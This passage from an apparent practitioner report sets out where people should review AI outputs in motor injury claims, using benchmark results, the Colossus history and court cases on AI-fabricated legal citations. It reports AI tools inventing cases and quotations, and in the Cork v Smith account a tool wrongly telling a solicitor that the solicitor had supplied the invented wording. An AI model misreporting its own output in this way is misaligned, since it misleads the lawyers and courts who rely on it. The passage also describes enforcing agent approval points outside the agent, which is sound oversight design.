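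Lonkar also points out that a system can have a better average score than another and still be worse at the task that matters most, such as telling a payment from a debt. The paper therefore recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that good scores elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it.

The firm saves the cost of review, but a claimant may bear the loss. If the firm counted only its own losses, an underpaid claimant who never complained would cost it nothing, and the rule would favour no review. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a missed error partly on the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave. By that measure, a review cost about 64% as much as an error, compared with 0.5% in the invented firm's figures. An injured driver is not a customer of the insurer she claims against and can't take her business elsewhere, so *L* has to include her loss.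 The firm should not subtract what the insurer saves by underpaying her, because the insurer had no right to keep that money.

A rule that counts the claimant's loss still allows many small savings to outweigh a large loss to one person, so it does not fully answer the objection. A claimant who is refused money can fairly expect a person to have looked at her case, which is the argument for reviewing every adverse decision even when the model is rarely wrong. The argument is stronger when the claimant is a child, or has no solicitor and struggles with the forms, because these claimants are less likely to notice an error and the same sum may matter more to them.

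The rule can also treat groups unfairly. It gives less protection to people with smaller claims, and someone on low pay will usually have a smaller claim for lost earnings. It doesn't account for groups whose files have a higher error rate, which might include people who write in a second language. The firm could send all files from such a group to a person until it has enough results to tell whether the error rate is higher. But review takes time, so the firm should also compare waiting times between groups, because the claimants it meant to protect may be paid later than others.

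Finally, *p* may be unknown. The firm has no error rate for an injury absent from its test files, or for a model that its supplier has just updated. It can use the upper end of the confidence interval when it has few data, and should review everything when it has none. Confidence scores are a poor substitute for a measured error rate, because a model may answer fluently when it has no good answer. When Demir removed the correct option, the six models that write text still chose a wrong one in 38–86% of cases.

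These objections lead to five triggers.

| Trigger | Example in a motor claim | What the cost rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decision | Denying liability, or offering less than the claimant asked for | The claimant bears the loss |
| High value | An error could cost more than £25,000 | One loss can wipe out years of savings |
| Vulnerable person | The claimant is a child | The same error does more harm |
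| Novel facts | An injury absent from the test files | Nobody knows the error rate |
| Irreversible act | An offer that the claimant could accept at once | Nobody can correct the error later |

If the triggers applied to 400 of the high-confidence valuations, the firm would spend another £6,000 a month and, at the average error rate, catch about one more error. That is poor value under the cost rule, but the extra spending is meant to protect the firm and its claimants in cases where the average figures are wrong.

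The triggers need narrow definitions because a broad reading of "adverse" would cover nearly every claim, as with "reduce" in Florida's failed bill. The firm could limit the trigger to refusals and to reductions above a set percentage, if the law allows it. Where possible, software should apply the triggers using facts on the file, such as a date of birth or the sum claimed. A trigger that depends on the model to identify vulnerable claimants will fail whenever the model misses one.

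### Agents that take several steps

Some systems also act on what they draft. An agent might read the medical report, value the injuries, write the offer, post it on the portal and arrange the payment without pausing. If each of these five steps were right 99% of the time and the errors were unrelated, the whole sequence would be right about 95% of the time. Accuracy can fall much further in long chains. When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among others, the six models correctly answered at least 92% of questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38–71% of those that needed five.

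A person should review the output before the first act that nobody can undo, which in this sequence is posting the offer. Reviewing the payment would be too late because the claimant would already have accepted the offer. Reading, calculating and drafting can run without a pause for review because the firm can throw the results away. Other irreversible acts include admitting liability, filing a court document and sending a claimant's medical records to someone outside the firm.

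Telling the agent to "ask before sending" is a weak safeguard, because it relies on the agent to follow the instruction. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose an architecture in which the application's specification sets the permitted actions and the points where a person must approve, and separate software enforces them. For the invented firm, this could mean that the agent has no login for posting offers. Once a named handler approves an offer, other software posts that exact text and amount. If the agent changes either, the approval lapses.

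The approval screen should show the handler the final letter, the source of each important fact, and the steps that led to the figure. The firm may also want an earlier check on a fact that everything else depends on, such as whether the report belongs to this claimant. Otherwise, the reviewer may have to reject an hour of work because of a mistake made at the start.

Pausing for approval can cause harm too. If the agent drafts a denial of liability and the approval never comes, the insurer will miss its deadline and be treated as having admitted liability in full. Each paused task therefore needs a deadline and a second person who is alerted before it passes.

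### What firms publish about their review points

Some law and accountancy firms have described where people review AI output. The law firm's entry in the table comes from the article by Macfarlanes, which gives general advice rather than the firm's own procedure. The other entries come from Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* and are based on what the firms said about themselves in interviews.

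| Firm | Published review point | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Macfarlanes, law firm | First review of AI drafts; validation of legal research | Which drafts need a full read; error rates |
| KPMG, accountancy firm | Any output that staff use for a business purpose, inside or outside the firm | How thorough the review is; what it catches |
| RSM, accountancy firm | Every client deliverable, with several levels of review for some work | How often the later levels find anything |
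| Armanino, accountancy firm | Categorised transactions, with extra scrutiny for low-confidence ones | The threshold; the error rate above it |
| Botkeeper, accounting software company | At first every recommendation, then those below 99% confidence, now none | Evidence that 99% was accurate; results since review ended |

RSM's process is the most detailed. When a model recommends compliance controls, the person who used it checks the recommendations first, followed by a senior colleague and then a manager, director or partner. Tax experts also read tax position papers. This might suit a document that earns a large fee, but four readers would be far too many for each of the invented firm's 6,000 monthly outputs.

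Armanino comes closest to routing by confidence. Its cash-flow tool scores each transaction, and staff check the low-scoring ones more closely. When someone leaves an entry unchanged, the tool treats it as correct and learns from it. That works if people check the entries. If a tired reviewer skips an incorrect one, the tool learns the mistake and may give it a higher score next time. Botkeeper's founder, Enrico Palmerino, told Accounting Today that people often ignore a request for a correction because it takes several minutes to deal with.

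Botkeeper's former threshold of 99% was close to the invented firm's break-even of 99.2%, but the similarity means little unless Botkeeper's scores were calibrated. The consequences of an error are also very different. A bookkeeper can usually move a transaction to the right category the next month, but an injured driver who accepts a low offer cannot reopen her claim. Botkeeper's decision to drop review is therefore no precedent for claims work, even if it was right for bookkeeping.

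None of these accounts gives an error rate, a catch rate or a sampling rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether people review at the right points. Comparable accounts from claims-handling companies are hard to find. An insurer that hires such a company should ask for its list of triggers for human review, its threshold, and the measured error rate on each side of that threshold, and write all three into the contract.

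## Review of claim valuations

Claims staff use "valuation" for at least four things a model can propose: a decision on whether anything is payable, the amount the insurer should reserve, the first offer, and the authorised settlement, which is the most a handler may agree to pay. A firm has to set review points for each separately, because the errors harm different people and become hard to correct at different times.

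| Output | Harm if it is wrong | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything is payable | A wrong refusal leaves the claimant with nothing unless she challenges it; a wrong admission binds the insurer | Before the response goes on the portal |
| Reserve | The insurer's accounts misstate what it owes | On large claims; for the rest, an actuary checks the averages |
| Opening offer | A claimant who accepts too little cannot reopen the claim | Before every injury offer in England |
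| Authorised settlement | Too low a limit pushes a fair claim towards court; too high a limit lets the insurer overpay | Before negotiation, and again when the evidence changes |

Individual errors matter least in the reserve, because figures that are too high and too low largely cancel out across 2,000 claims. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out. If claims settle for £3,100 on average and the model reserves 5% too little, the invented firm's insurers will put aside £310,000 too little for each month's claims. No handler would notice £155 missing from one file, but an actuary would notice the bias when comparing reserves with settlements, although portal claims take about a year to settle. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) suggests that models could extract injury severity and treatment details from claim files, so that reserves better reflect the differences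 between claims.

A reserve is a poor starting point for an offer because it may allow for legal costs or for the injury turning out worse than expected. The firm should therefore hide the reserve from the handler until the handler has valued the claim.

A model told to draft an opening offer may build in a discount, as negotiators often do, and the FCA has criticised low first offers on vehicles. It is safer to have the model estimate the claim's value and have a person justify any gap between that estimate and the offer.

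### How well models decide whole claims

*InsClaimBench* shows where models go wrong when they decide a claim from start to finish. Its researchers and a group of claims experts broke motor, property and health insurance down into rules that are each true or false on the evidence, such as whether an event fell within the insurance period. The experts wrote formulas that combine the rules into three findings: whether the policy and claimant qualify, what happened and what caused the loss, and whether the cover applies. These findings determine whether the insurer pays and how much.

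GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the claim files to fit answers chosen in advance. The 3,780 cases form 375 families, each with a base claim and versions of it with selected facts changed. The cases contain 86,656 rule judgments, about 23 per case.

The six models made the right payout decision in 74–80% of cases (76–87% for motor), but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48–73%. An amount counted as right only if it was within one unit of currency or 0.01% of the reference answer, whichever was larger, so some of the amounts marked wrong were close.

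Four claims experts, working in two pairs, checked about 10% of the case families without seeing the reference answers. They were right on about 97% of decisions and 96% of amounts. The comparison slightly favors the experts because they had the rules and calculation instructions in front of them, whereas the models used the claim file to decide whether to pay, without seeing the text of the individual rules. A firm might close part of the gap by giving its model the rules.

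The experts' scores on single rules are harder to interpret. They judged 94% of rules correctly and made no mistakes on the rules in 92% of cases. If cases have similar numbers of rules, the experts must have got about four-fifths of the rules wrong, on average, in the cases where they made any mistake. Perhaps they occasionally misread a whole case, or the researchers calculated the two figures differently. The experts' scores for decisions and amounts seem more reliable.

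### How small errors add up

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.48% of single rules correctly, the best of the six models, but it got every rule right in only 36.90% of cases. If each of 23 judgments has a 95.48% chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all 23 are right is 0.9548²³, or about 35%, which is close to the observed rate. Under the same assumption, the model would need to judge about 99.5% of single rules correctly to get every rule right in nine cases out of ten.

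Errors are sometimes related. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 87.13% of rules correctly. By the same calculation, about 4% of cases should have had no errors, but 26.51% had none, so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the cases.

Models also repeat particular mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged whether an expense fell under an exclusion in 44% of the relevant property cases. A firm that finds a weakness like this in its own test can have a handler decide that point in every file, so it doesn't need a confidence score to route the work.

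The next table divides GPT-5.6 Sol's results by whether it got the rules and the decision right.

| Share of cases | Correct payout decision | Wrong payout decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule right | 31.9% | 5.1% |
| At least one rule wrong | 48.2% | 14.9% |

A reviewer who checked only the payout decision, and never made a mistake, would stop 20 of every 100 cases and pass 80, but 48 of those 80 would contain at least one wrong rule. Kimi K2.6, the best model on payout decisions, got every rule right in only 14.68% of cases, the lowest share of any model. High accuracy on payout decisions is therefore weak evidence that the findings in the file are right.

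Many of these errors did no harm. The researchers asked for the rules and the decision in separate requests, so a wrong rule did not affect the accompanying decision. But a claims system may copy the model's findings into a letter or use them in a later calculation, where errors can do damage. In one of the benchmark's health examples, a patient has a bill of 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 is not covered and another source has already paid 10,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 yuan that remains and all of the rest, so the patient receives 7,000. A model that missed the earlier payment but did the arithmetic correctly would arrive at 17,000.

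Errors that do no harm at first can also matter when the facts change. In the altered versions of each claim, some of the three findings should have changed. When a model had got the original finding right, it still got the new one wrong 29–40% of the time. In 11% of the pairs of original and altered claims where GPT-5.6 Sol had judged every changed rule correctly and got the original amount right, it still got the new amount wrong. So if a second medical report arrives after a handler has approved a valuation, the firm should treat the approval as lapsed and have someone review the claim again.

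Reviewers with little time should probably start with causation. All six models were least accurate on what happened and what caused the loss, at 70–76%. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 754 wrong payout decisions, and in 425 of them it was also wrong about what happened or what caused the loss. When it was wrong about whether the policy and claimant qualified, its payout decision was wrong more often (63% of the time, against 42% for causation errors), but it made far fewer of these errors. In a motor injury claim, the equivalent question is whether the collision caused the injury.

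The benchmark's files are synthetic text written to support a definite answer, while a real file may have blurred scans, missing pages and conflicting opinions from two doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the original cases but probably gained little from this, since decision accuracy changed by no more than 1.1 percentage points when a DeepSeek model wrote them instead. The six models tested do not include any of the strongest released in September 2026, which may do better.

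The invented firm's 2% error rate looks very low compared with these results. Its test is easier because about a quarter of its claims fall under the tariff alone and its assessors accept a range of figures for the rest.

### Putting a figure on an injury

The benchmark's payouts follow from formulas, but there is no formula for valuing an injured knee. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a more similar problem, using 14,575 judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights had decided what to award for suffering, humiliation and similar harm. Judges set these sums case by case without a published formula, and sometimes award nothing. The researchers removed the award and everything that hinted at it, then asked models to predict the sum from the facts.

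The researchers tested each method on 2,897 of the later cases. Always guessing the median of the earlier awards missed the true figure by €11,006 on average. GPT-5.4 missed by €25,438 with simple instructions, and by €16,266 when the researchers guided it through the relevant considerations. The best prompted model missed by €10,782, barely better than the constant guess. A conventional statistical model trained on features of past cases did best, at €9,881.

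A few very large awards inflate these averages, but GPT-5.4 also did worse than the constant guess on typical cases, with a median error of about €5,000 compared with €3,200. Showing it five similar past cases, with their awards and the court's reasons, raised its average error to €22,051, although this helped another model. A firm that plans to show its model comparable settlements should test whether they improve the model's valuations.

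A model can overvalue a claim by adding up its parts without adjusting the total, a mistake familiar to anyone who values injuries. In a case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted €450,000, but the court awarded €12,500 in total. The model had apparently multiplied a sum for one person by the number of applicants, while the judges had set a single figure for the whole case. A model would make a smaller version of the same mistake if it added the awards for the knee injuries and the whiplash in *Rabot* without deducting for the overlap.

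Pu and colleagues also gave two AI agents the sum the applicants had claimed and the court's reasoning about the award. This roughly halved their errors, from €18,220 to €8,810 in one case. The experiment did not separate the effect of the claimed sum from that of the reasoning, which often revealed that the award was zero. But an insurer should run the same files with the claimed sum removed to find out whether its model values the injury or merely adjusts the claimant's demand. A model that merely adjusts the demand may undervalue the claims of people who ask for too little.

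These results concern human rights awards rather than injury settlements, and GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model. The researchers also point out that several awards could be legally defensible on the same facts. Still, the results do not support letting a model on its own set the non-tariff part of an offer.

### What Colossus taught insurers

Insurers used software to value injuries long before language models existed. The American insurer Allstate introduced the Colossus program in 1995 and 1996, and the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes how it worked. A claims adjuster entered the details of the injury and treatment, using about 600 injury profiles. About 10,000 rules converted these details into severity points, and a curve converted the points into a range of dollar values for pain and suffering. The adjuster entered medical bills and lost wages separately,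 and decided how much the claimant was to blame.

Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate "tuned" the curve to match recent settlements in each of 119 regions. An adjuster could read every medical report carefully and still make low offers all year if the curve was too low.

American insurance regulators began examining Allstate's use of Colossus in 2009. Until then the program had been a "black box to regulators", a New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010). Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the regulators found Allstate had not tuned it consistently across regions, but identified no systemic underpayment. Allstate paid $10 million, which went towards training examiners. It agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, to use a uniform method for choosing the claims on which the program was tuned, and to strengthen its audits. Under the agreement, it could not require adjusters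 to settle solely on the program's figure or reward them for settling near it.

Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, accused insurers of using such programs to underpay people on a large scale. Mark Romano had been Allstate's chief expert on Colossus and by then worked for the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group. According to the report, an insurer could tune the program to cut every recommendation by 20%, leave jury awards out of the settlements used for tuning, or train adjusters to enter a milder injury than the doctor had diagnosed. For example, if a scan showed a herniated disc but no pressure on the spine, the adjuster might record a soft tissue injury.

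The regulators' finding doesn't fully answer these allegations. Their examiners analysed data on nearly two million claims and worked for more than 8,500 hours, but the regulators decided they didn't need to review individual claim files. If an adjuster had entered the milder injury, the data would show a modest payment that fit that injury, and only the medical report would show the problem. Romano's account comes from inside the company, but he was campaigning for tighter regulation. His evidence that insurers could manipulate the program does not establish how many claimants lost money.

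With Colossus, a person read the medical report and the program applied fixed rules to that person's entries. A language model may read the report itself, so a reviewer also has to check its output against the report to find errors that an adjuster could once have prevented.

The model's instructions and any past settlements it draws on replace the tuning curve. One change to them can alter thousands of offers, so a senior person should approve it as they would a very large settlement. Following two of the terms Allstate accepted, the firm should also never set handlers a target for agreeing with the model or pay them more for agreeing.

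### Authority limits and value bands

Claims departments already use settlement authority limits, which set the largest sum a handler can agree without approval from someone more senior. Firms can apply the same limits to valuations that a model helped produce, because a claim's value roughly indicates how much one mistake could cost. The invented firm might use these bands for its English injury claims, where a handler has to take part in every offer anyway.

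| Highest plausible value | Who approves the offer | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £5,000 | The handler | Control sample |
| £5,000 to £25,000 | The handler and a senior handler | The senior handler reads the medical report |
| Over £25,000 | A manager, and the insurer if the contract requires it | A second person values the claim independently |

The firm should choose the band using the highest of the model's figure, the handler's own estimate and the sum the claimant has asked for, rather than the model's figure alone. If the model misses a brain injury and values a £40,000 claim at £4,000, its figure alone would put the claim in the band with the least review. Using the highest figure still fails if the handler misses the injury too and the claimant has named no sum, so any sign of a serious injury in the file, such as a hospital admission, should also move the claim up a band.

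Approval can make offers worse as well as better. Romano and Hunter call it a "red flag" if an adjuster needs a superior to approve the Colossus result before making an offer, because the superior may press for a lower figure. They also complain that Allstate's agreement restricted incentives for adjusters but not for their managers. This is a fair warning about badly designed approval, but not a good reason to let a junior handler settle a £40,000 claim alone. The firm can reduce the risk by not tying managers' bonuses to average payments and requiring a written reason whenever an approver lowers a figure.

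### Why a value limit misses small underpayments

Approval limits are designed to catch large individual mistakes, so they don't catch a small mistake that a firm repeats on thousands of claims. The compensation the FCA announced for underpaid car claims averages about £740 a motorist. Few insurers would ask a manager to approve a sum that small. Insurers' automatic deductions for existing damage were especially unfair to careful drivers, whose cars had less damage.

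Something similar could happen with injuries. Suppose 1,800 of the invented firm's monthly claims are worth less than £5,000, with an average value of £2,500, and the model undervalues all of them by 8%. If handlers adopt its figures, claimants lose an average of £200 each, or £360,000 a month in total. None of the claims reaches the £5,000 limit. Most would also pass the firm's accuracy test, because its assessors accept figures up to 10% below the lower of their two valuations.

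The firm can find this bias by averaging the differences instead of counting errors. For each valuation in the control sample, it subtracts the assessor's figure from the model's and divides the result by the assessor's figure. It keeps the minus signs, so only high valuations can offset low ones.

Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so many individual valuations differ widely. The average of 100 unrelated files then has a standard error of 20 ÷ √100, or two points, and a 95% confidence interval of about four points either side. After a single month, the interval around an average of –8% would run from about –12% to –4%, well below zero. If the firm looked at only 25 files from one type of claim, the interval would widen to about eight points either side, and the firm would need to combine several months of results. It should also average the differences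 between the final offers and the assessors' figures, since claimants receive the offers.

The method works only if the assessors are right on average. If they learned to value claims from years of low settlements, they may undervalue claims by the same 8%, and the average difference will then be zero. The firm should therefore compare some of their valuations with court awards for similar injuries. Claims that reach court are not typical, but judges don't base their awards on the insurer's past settlements.

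### One injury claim, step by step

Suppose a driver has whiplash, mild anxiety about driving and an injured wrist after a collision. The tariff that applied in *Rabot* also applies to her claim, and sets a single sum for whiplash combined with a minor psychological injury such as hers. A medical expert who examined her eight months after the accident wrote in his or her report that the whiplash and anxiety were expected to resolve ten months after the accident, and the wrist injury in "a further four months".

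The model reads the claim form, both drivers' accounts and the medical report. It extracts the main facts with a page reference for each, proposes admitting liability in full, suggests a reserve and drafts a valuation. The claims system stores the figures where the handler can't yet see them.

The handler starts with the original documents. They read the drivers' accounts and decide that the insured driver was fully at fault, then read the medical report and accept that the collision caused all the claimant's injuries. They record the recovery periods, the value of each injury, the deduction for overlap and a short reason for each judgement. They set a range of £3,000 to £3,400 for the authorised settlement. Once they submit their entries, the system locks the entries and shows the model's version.

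| | Model | Handler |
|---|---|---|
| Whiplash and anxiety | Ten months, £1,390 | Ten months, £1,390 |
| Wrist | Four months, £1,500 | Twelve months, £2,500 |
| Deduction for overlap | £600 | £700 |
| Total | £2,290 | £3,190 |

The software compares the facts before the totals and finds that the recovery periods for the wrist don't match. The model treated "a further four months" as four months from the accident. Its arithmetic is correct, so a handler who saw only the £2,290 and the calculation would have had little reason to object. If the claimant had accepted an offer of £2,290, she would have lost £900.

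If any fact that affects the value does not match, the handler goes back to the relevant page. If the totals differ by more than 20%, the claim goes to a senior handler, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Here the gap is 28%, so the senior handler reads the report, confirms the twelve months and authorises a settlement of up to £3,400. The handler offers £3,190. There are no further deductions because liability is fully admitted and there are no benefits or interim payments to subtract.

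The comparison can also expose a handler's mistake. If the handler had overlooked the wrist and the model had included it, the mismatch would have led the handler to recheck the same page. If both had misread the report in the same way, the claim would have gone through, and only a control sample might have revealed the error.

When the handler's and the model's valuations broadly agree, the firm should still offer the handler's figure, not the average of the two. If the model was 8% too low on every claim and the handler was right, averaging would make every offer 4% too low.

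The 20% limit may escalate too many claims at first, because experienced handlers can differ by more than that on the same claim. Clearer guidance on what common injuries are worth would be a better way to reduce escalations than a higher limit, which would hide disagreements.

Wilson Elser's *AI in Insurance Claims and Legal Practice* (2026) advises claims staff to record their own judgement at every critical decision and to explain any disagreement with the AI output. In this claim, a useful note would give the page of the medical report, the two readings of "a further four months" and the reason for choosing twelve months. A note that said only "AI output reviewed and amended" would not show a later reader what the reviewer changed or why.

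If the driver then sends a new report giving an 18-month recovery time for her wrist, the process starts again. The handler revalues the injury before seeing the model's new figure. The authorised settlement lapses, and someone must approve a new one. The firm also updates the reserve, which is still based on the shorter recovery.

Valuing claims this way takes longer than checking a draft. If the 1,470 monthly claims that need judgement take 20 minutes each and the 530 tariff-only claims take five, handlers will spend about 534 hours a month on them, compared with 333 hours for ten-minute reviews. At the firm's rates, the extra time costs about £18,000 a month. Each wrong valuation loses the firm an average of £3,000, so it would have to catch six more of the 40 made each month to cover that cost, raising its catch rate from 60% to 75%.

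## Review of letters and court documents

The depth of review should depend on what a document commits the firm to, because a recipient can often hold the firm to a document once it has gone out. If the draft letter to the claimant with the injured wrist offers £2,190 instead of £3,190, the handler's careful valuation is wasted, because she sees only the letter.

### What each document commits the firm to

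| Document | What it commits the firm to | Review before it goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Almost nothing, if it only confirms receipt | None; control sample |
| Request for information | Little, though a wrong request delays the claim | Software checks; control sample |
| Explanation of cover | A reading of the policy that the customer may act on | A handler compares it with the policy |
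| Offer | A settlement, as soon as the claimant accepts | The handler who set the offer reads the final letter |
| Denial | A refusal and the reasons for it | The handler reads it in full against their own note of the reasons |
| Admission | Liability that the insurer can rarely withdraw | Someone with authority to admit liability reads it in full |
| Court document | Facts and law that the signatory vouches for | A lawyer reads it in full and checks every authority and factual claim |

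An acknowledgement belongs in the top row only if it confirms receipt and does nothing else. If a model adds that "our driver accepts that he caused the collision", the letter is an admission, even if its title says it is an acknowledgement. The safest acknowledgement is a fixed text with blanks for the name, date and reference number, which ordinary mail-merge software can fill in without a language model.

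A firm that wants the model to answer the claimant's questions in the same letter should sort drafts by their content. Software can hold any draft that mentions money, fault, cover or refusal until a handler has read it. This word search will also hold some harmless letters. Each takes two minutes to read, at a cost of about £3, but a missed admission could cost thousands. Emails and portal messages need the same check.

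Denials are worth reading in full on cost alone. Each month the invented firm sends roughly 460 letters that do not make a full admission, and spending five minutes on each would take 38 hours and cost £3,450. If 2% of the letters contain a material error and readers catch 60% of those, catching each error costs about £625. A claimant who wrongly gives up a £3,100 claim loses about five times that.

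### What the reviewer checks in a letter

| Check | Compare with | Error that a fluent draft can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The claim form | The letter names the other driver as the claimant |
| Dates | The claim form and medical report | A wrong accident date puts the claim under the wrong tariff |
| Sums | The authorised offer | The letter gives the total before deductions |
| Policy wording | The policy in force on the day of the accident | The draft quotes an exclusion from a later edition |
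| Deadlines | The protocol or court order | The draft counts calendar days instead of business days |
| Admissions | The liability decision | The draft concedes an injury that the handler disputed |
| Required notices | The firm's current list for that kind of letter | The draft omits how to contest an automated decision |
| Signs of vulnerability | The whole file, including notes of calls | The letter sends settlement terms directly to a child |

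Software can compare the names, dates, sums and reference numbers in a letter with the claims record almost instantly, and should do so for every letter, including those no reviewer reads. Because this comparison won't catch mistakes in the record itself, the reviewer still has to check offers and denials against the original documents.

A person is most useful for checks that depend on meaning. Suppose a handler accepts that the insured driver was at fault but disputes that the low-speed collision injured anyone. The model drafts, "We accept that our insured caused the accident, and we are sorry for the injuries you suffered." Every name and date in the letter is correct, but "the injuries you suffered" appears to concede the only point in dispute.

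The reasons in a denial need particular care because a model can write a persuasive reason for refusing a claim whether or not anyone relied on it when deciding. The handler should write down the real reason before asking for a draft. Otherwise the letter may give grounds that nobody considered, and the claimant will spend her time answering the wrong point.

The reviewer should also consider whether the recipient can use the letter. If someone else has been writing for the claimant, or a call note records that she struggles to read, the firm may need to telephone her or write to a representative. A model can simplify the wording, but the reviewer then needs to check the letter again because the model may have dropped a condition or a deadline.

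### Checking a legal authority

A lawyer also needs to check each case, statute or rule that a court document cites. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) lists suitable sources, including the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

1. **Existence:** search for the name and the reference separately, and confirm that both lead to the same authority.
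2. **Quotation:** find the quoted words in the source, and copy them from there with the paragraph number.
3. **Support:** read enough around the passage to confirm that the court decided the point, and was not just describing one side's argument.
4. **Current law:** look for later appeals, conflicting decisions and amendments, and confirm which version applied on the relevant date.

A case's name and reference need separate searches because an invented case can carry a real reference. One invented housing case in *Ayinde* carried the number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The document that cited it also stated that a section of the Housing Act required a council to provide accommodation during a review. The section is real, but it says the council "may" do so, and anyone who read it to check whether it supported the claim would have noticed.

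The *Mazur* litigation shows why a lawyer needs to check the current law. In early 2026 a solicitor could have relied on the High Court's decision on unauthorised staff. The Court of Appeal reversed it on 31 March, so relying on it after that would have been wrong, even in a document that quoted it accurately and described it fairly. A model trained before that date might still repeat the old decision as current law.

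Asking the model to confirm its own citation does not replace opening the source. The High Court describes the American case *Mata v Avianca*, in which a judge ordered a lawyer to produce decisions that nobody could find. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of looking for them, and gave the court the result. The High Court also doubted that telling a tool not to answer when unsure reduces the risk much.

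Checking a defence that cites three authorities, at ten minutes each, would take 30 of the 45 minutes allowed earlier for each court document. An insurer's solicitor should also check the claimant's authorities. CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* describes an attempt to appeal against findings of fundamental dishonesty using authorities that included one fabricated by AI. Fundamental dishonesty is often an issue in injury claims.

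### How false citations got past reviewers

In *Ayinde*, a pupil barrister drafted and signed the grounds for a housing claim against a London council, citing five cases that did not exist. The law centre that instructed her did not normally verify barristers' citations, and its solicitor had not imagined that a barrister would cite an invented case. When the council's solicitor could not find the cases, a paralegal asked the barrister for copies several times but received none. The barrister drafted a reply to the council that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it after its solicitor changed only "I" and "me" to "we".

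The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI, and the court did not establish how she had obtained the cases. The case is therefore weaker evidence about AI than its reputation suggests. It is still good evidence about review, because anyone who had looked up the five case names would have found the problem, whatever its origin.

The same judgment covers a claim for £89.4 million in which the client did legal research with AI tools and search engines. His solicitor, at Primus Solicitors, relied on this research without checking it. A schedule prepared for the judge listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

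In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added false citations to two routine motions. The lawyer who drafted the motions had sent them to his supervisors, including the partner, who asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two ordinary points and added the results without opening them. The drafter checked the additions for spelling and grammar, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. The partner's changes appeared as tracked edits in one motion but as plain text in the other, so there they looked like the drafter's own work.

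The opposing side found five false citations in the motions. Butler Snow had an AI committee and written AI policies, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that the judge considered the firm's efforts to prevent the misconduct reasonable.

More people reviewed the Chicago Housing Authority's motion in a lead paint case. The law firm Goldberg Segalla had defended the authority in the case, which ended in judgments of more than $32 million, according to Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025). A partner drafted the motion to challenge the outcome and cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case that ChatGPT had invented. She told the court that she had not thought ChatGPT could invent cases. Three other lawyers at the firm and the client's in-house lawyer reviewed the draft, according to Above the Law, quoting the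 Chicago Tribune. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that one of the three, the final reviewer, signed off on the motion.

Goldberg Segalla's policy at the time banned AI altogether, as the law firm HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble* also notes. The ban did not stop the drafter, and it may have made her colleagues less likely to suspect a fabrication. Above the Law (2025) reports that the opposing lawyers reviewed the firm's earlier filings and alleged further false citations. According to HeplerBroom, their own motion for sanctions included a quotation that ChatGPT had invented and attributed it to a real judgment on lawyers' candour.

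Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for errors in an emergency motion (Bloomberg Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). Its opponents had found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek. Before using AI, the firm's lawyers must take a course that teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything" (The Star, *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says*, 2026). The firm told the judge that it had not followed its own protocols. Its ordinary review before filing also missed the errors (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*).

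The fullest record of a failed review comes from Pinsent Masons, which gave the court 59 pages of conversation between a junior solicitor and the firm's AI tool. The High Court's *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (2026) reconstructs events from these pages. The firm had applied to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else, and the judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. The junior solicitor put the question to the tool, which produced wording that granted this power and attributed it to a real rule. The rule's actual wording is completely different.

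The tool's reply included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The junior solicitor emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. On 30 March, a partner read the draft letter to the court and replied that it looked "good to go". Because the partner had already checked it, the senior associate gave it only a cursory review and approved it at 2.10pm.

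Seventeen minutes later, the junior solicitor again asked the tool for the exact wording. The tool repeated the invented text and again advised checking it. When the solicitor asked where the quotation had come from, the tool replied that the solicitor had supplied it. The solicitor removed the quotation marks, left the words in italics after "which provides as follows", and sent the letter at 2.51pm. Neither supervisor knew about the late change or the warnings. The judge looked up the rule and found the error himself.

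He did not make final findings about the three lawyers, and the junior solicitor had given no evidence. But the times of the messages show the gap in the process. Two people approved the letter, and then its author changed it in response to a doubt that neither approver had heard about.

The next table shows the check that would have caught each error first.

| Lawyers | Error | First check to catch it |
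|---|---|---|
| Pupil barrister, *Ayinde* | Five invented cases | Existence |
| Pupil barrister, *Ayinde* | A statutory power described as a duty | Support |
| Primus Solicitors | 18 invented cases among 45 citations | Existence |
| Primus Solicitors | Real cases with false quotations or no relevance | Quotation or support |
| Butler Snow | Four citations whose name and reference did not lead to one real case | Existence |
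| Butler Snow | A real case that did not support the point | Support |
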